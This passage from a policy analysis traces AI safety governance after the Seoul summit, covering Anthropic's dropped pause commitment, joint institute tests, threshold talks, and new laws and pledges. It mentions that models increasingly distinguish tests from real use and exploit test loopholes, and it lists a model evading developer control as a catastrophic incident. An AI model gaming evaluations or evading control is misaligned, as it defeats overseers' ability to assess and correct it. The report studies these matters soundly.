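Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Until February 2026, it described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Under that commitment, Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready when a model reached the next level of capability.

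Anthropic's own policy always allowed an exception to halting. In the first version, which was in force when Anthropic signed the Commitments, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened it so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. METR dates the second version to October 2024, five months after Anthropic signed the Seoul promise to halt, which had no exception.

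Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons, from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously presented as its own commitment. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if others lagged behind, but it now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

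Anthropic justified the change by describing catastrophic risk as a collective action problem, since the risk depends on every frontier developer. It argued that a company that stopped alone would fall behind without removing the danger. Less careful companies would then lead, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

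Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also argued that a rule forcing a costly pause once a model is dangerous gives the company a motive to find that the model is not dangerous. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The argument is awkward for Anthropic because dropping the pause is only one way to relieve that pressure, and the same argument is a good reason to let someone else judge whether a model is dangerous.

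Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Garfinkel directs. They disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that breaking a commitment to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, and that pausing would have been a credible warning to everyone else. If Anthropic instead admits to unacceptable risk in a report and justifies deploying anyway, they thought, the effect would be much smaller. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adopting the new transparency measures. And if the real problem is collective action, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

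They ended up more favourable. If Anthropic had kept the commitment, they thought, it would have either fallen behind or used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the risk it was adding. Being open about its limits seemed better to them than either. They also valued the addition of a public list of safety goals and regular reports on overall risk, including risk from some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic still sets the goals and, in most cases, judges its own progress.

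The case for candour is good, but accepting it means conceding a lot to the critics of Seoul. Gallagher recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, two months after the summit, that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic itself gave competitive pressure as a main reason for the change.

### Did the retreat break the halt promise?

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making them depend on what competitors do. By the Seoul deadline, Google DeepMind had already written in its framework that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend" on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

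For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, complained to Axios that the method penalises open models. The grades depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement, but the finding about pauses depends on it less because anyone can compare the old and new policies. Williams and Freund describe the same change at Anthropic, though they view it more favourably.

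Paragraph IV has no exception for competitors, so it is hard to reconcile with a policy under which a company could call a risk unacceptable and deploy anyway.

The companies' best defence is the clause that lets their approaches evolve, provided they explain why in public. In AGORA's copy of the text, the clause applies to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which, read literally, includes the halt promise. Anthropic certainly explained its change, but the clause justifies changes only by the state of the science. That covers Karnofsky's claim that the very highest security standards are not yet achievable. It does not cover the argument that competitors will not wait. Anthropic's change therefore looks like a departure from its Seoul promise, and the clause defends only part of it. Anthropic evidently sees no conflict, since in July 2026 its *Transparency Hub* still listed the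 revised policy among the ways it was meeting or working towards its voluntary commitments, including those from Seoul.

A company that withdraws a promise to stop has not necessarily broken it. These assessments include no claim that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta went ahead with a model after concluding that its risks exceeded a threshold and could not be mitigated. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is closer to such a claim, but OpenAI disputes that its rule applied. The clearest case of a company releasing a model that exceeded its own published limit is Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI considered low-risk.

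## What governments did with the Seoul agreements

Governments promised less in Seoul than companies did. They planned to link their AI safety institutes in a network and to work on shared risk thresholds. They launched the network within six months but never agreed on thresholds. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU went further than either plan and wrote safety frameworks into law.

### From a statement to a network

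The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* presented the Statement of Intent as a commitment to launch the network, but the statement expressed only an ambition. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* pointed out that the members still had to settle goals, deliverables and timelines over the following months.

TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, had announced the network in Seoul. Her department and the State Department hosted its launch in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The United States became the network's first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

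The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had agreed to the Statement of Intent but did not join separately from the EU. Kenya joined even though it was not a party to the Statement. Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* described China as "notable by its absence".

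In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and said it was building on the Statement of Intent. It began with three subjects: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of large general-purpose models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content. It also announced the findings of the members' first joint test.

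### What the joint tests found

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led that first test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it made up facts when it was supposed to rely on a supplied text. Small differences in method affected the results. Two institutes can put the same question to the same model and get different scores if, for instance, one words the prompt differently or lets the model reason at greater length. The parties to the Statement of Intent had wanted institutes to be able to interpret each other's results, and the test showed that this would take considerable work.

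Singapore's institute led a second exercise, in time for the Paris summit in February 2025. The institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI model graded the answers. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the AI grader did not always agree with the humans. An institute that tests a model only in English could therefore overestimate its safety in other languages, and one that relies on an automated grader might miss the weaker safeguards.

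The third exercise, in mid-2025, covered agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. The institutes focused on problems with the tests themselves, since methods for testing agents were still immature. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every member except the United States.

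These exercises improved methods but did not check new frontier models. The first two used models that anyone could already download. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, but under their own agreements with the companies.

### The institutes drop "safety"

In February 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected to leaving out bias. In June, the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation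 "under the guise of national security" and presented the new centre as friendlier to innovators.

The network changed its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December. Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the network's "evolving priorities" and would help the science of evaluation keep pace with the technology.

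This explains why "measurement" and "evaluation" are in the new name, but not why the members dropped "safety". A more sceptical reading is that the other members were accommodating an American government that disliked the word. The timing supports this but does not prove it. The stated purpose had also changed. In 2024, the members aimed to advance AI safety, whereas the British announcement of 2025 stressed public trust as a condition for people adopting AI.

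The network's work changed less than its name, since the joint tests had been about evaluation methods from the start. Most of the leading Western developers are American, so the new name was probably worth accepting if it helped to keep the United States in the network.

### Guidance for testers

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out some basics that members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what they are trying to find out before they design a test, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are. Members did not settle how flexible report templates should be, how much to disclose about tests of dangerous abilities, or whether every test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the ability could lead to harm.

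In July 2026, the network met in Seoul alongside a major machine learning conference and completed its first best-practice guidance. The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, make tests comparable, keep records and debug, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. This matters a great deal for the thresholds in the Commitments. Suppose a model fails a hacking task on its first try but succeeds when testers give it better tools and ten attempts. A company that ran only the first test would conclude that the model was below its threshold, even though a more patient attacker could get it to complete the task.

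Three institutes published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Canada's argued that evaluators should disclose a test's purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model or cheat on the test. France's advised evaluators with limited resources to first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. Singapore's explained how to test a whole AI system, including the tools and software around the model. The members plan to work on agents next.

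The network cannot regulate companies, decide whether a model is released, or make a company hand over a model or follow the guidance. The EU, which is a member, regulates frontier developers, but its power to do so comes from European law. Good testing methods may also not be enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

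### No shared thresholds

The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the Paris summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveyed experts and held a public consultation on the subject. At the summit, the OECD and the British institute then hosted a discussion among AI companies, European officials, researchers, and people from the nuclear and aviation industries.

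*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of that session on the OECD's website, helps explain why agreement was difficult. American aviation regulators require failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could set a similar number for frontier AI, because there is little data on past accidents and a general-purpose model can cause harm in many ways. Others replied that the nuclear industry had also been new when it began to discuss thresholds.

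A second difficulty was translating between thresholds based on a model's capabilities and those based on risk. Participants noticed that companies mostly set thresholds for the same areas (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy). But participants also thought that "how safe is safe enough" depends on values, which precise numbers can hide.

The session left questions open, including what should happen if a model crosses a threshold. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration set a shared threshold, and no later agreement among the Seoul governments appears to have done so. The ministers had promised only to work on proposals, so they arguably kept their word, but without a shared threshold each company continued to set its own.

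### Safety frameworks become law

Bengio and colleagues noted that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to make parts of it legal requirements.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models when they release them. They must also notify the state of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

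The Commitments had no penalties and no duty to report incidents. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk, while the ministers never agreed on a definition. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Qualifying incidents include a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon and a model evading its developer's control. These are close to the two examples the ministers gave in Seoul. But companies still set their own thresholds under this definition, and the law has no equivalent of the promise to halt.

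OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex a month after SB 53 took effect, so the dispute over whether the company had followed its own framework was also potentially a legal one. This is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, which were voluntary. But the risk of being fined for breaking a precise promise also gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but companies have only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part of the act most like the promise in Seoul to halt, but it was removed when Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's. The act takes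 effect in January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest of the three to the Commitments in substance. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties to assess and reduce severe risks apply to the most powerful models on the European market whether or not their developers have signed. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

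Under that chapter, companies give their framework and a risk report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They must use independent evaluators in most cases, and may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the act. The Code requires less public disclosure than the Seoul commitments, because companies need to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where this helps to manage the risk. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised in Seoul, signed the Code.

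Lawmakers gave Seoul little explicit credit. California's legislature justified SB 53 partly by noting that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among major developers, though not all of them reported consistently. That is roughly the path from voluntary standards to regulation that Hendrycks had predicted, but the practice was older than the summit. In February 2024, three months before Seoul, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, had introduced an earlier bill requiring written safety protocols, which the governor later vetoed. Europe had at least a personal link to Seoul, since Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. Seoul probably made these laws easier to pass by giving more companies a framework to start from, but lawmakers would likely have attempted them anyway.

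### New pledges in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a series of cybersecurity incidents involving AI agents, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. All six companies had also signed the Seoul Commitments. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Joint Commitment.

Each company promised four "layers" of control, quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026): internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The promise of an external auditor or evaluator is firmer than anything the Commitments require on outside evaluation. But the auditor assesses whether a company's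 controls are "operating as intended", not whether a model is safe enough to release, so a company with lax standards and well-run controls could pass. None of the four layers involves a threshold or a promise to halt.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

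In December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the auditors had no deadline for finishing. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called the companies' deadlines "binding" but added that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan's word, "voluntary", therefore seems more accurate.

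The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are much less specific. They came out of a meeting King Charles III held with AI leaders in Scotland in September. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that the ten principles include human control and AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that they acknowledge "potential existential risks". LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) names most of these companies only as participants, and says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

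Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, wants governments to go further. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), calls the agreement the Manchester Compact.

| Text | Parties | Main content | Enforcement |
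|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies from six countries | Published frameworks, thresholds, halt promise | None |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Six American companies and President Trump | Internal controls, external auditors, board oversight | None announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Several large AI companies, though accounts differ on whether they signed | Ten general principles, including human control | None; legal status unclear |
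| Manchester Compact, proposed for November 2027 | G20 governments, if they agree | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Not settled |

The main difference between the Compact and Seoul would be who takes part. China belongs to the G20, so its government would have a say in the text from the beginning, unlike with the Seoul Declaration. Britain would also need the agreement of the United States, whose president still opposes federal AI legislation and prefers to let companies regulate themselves.
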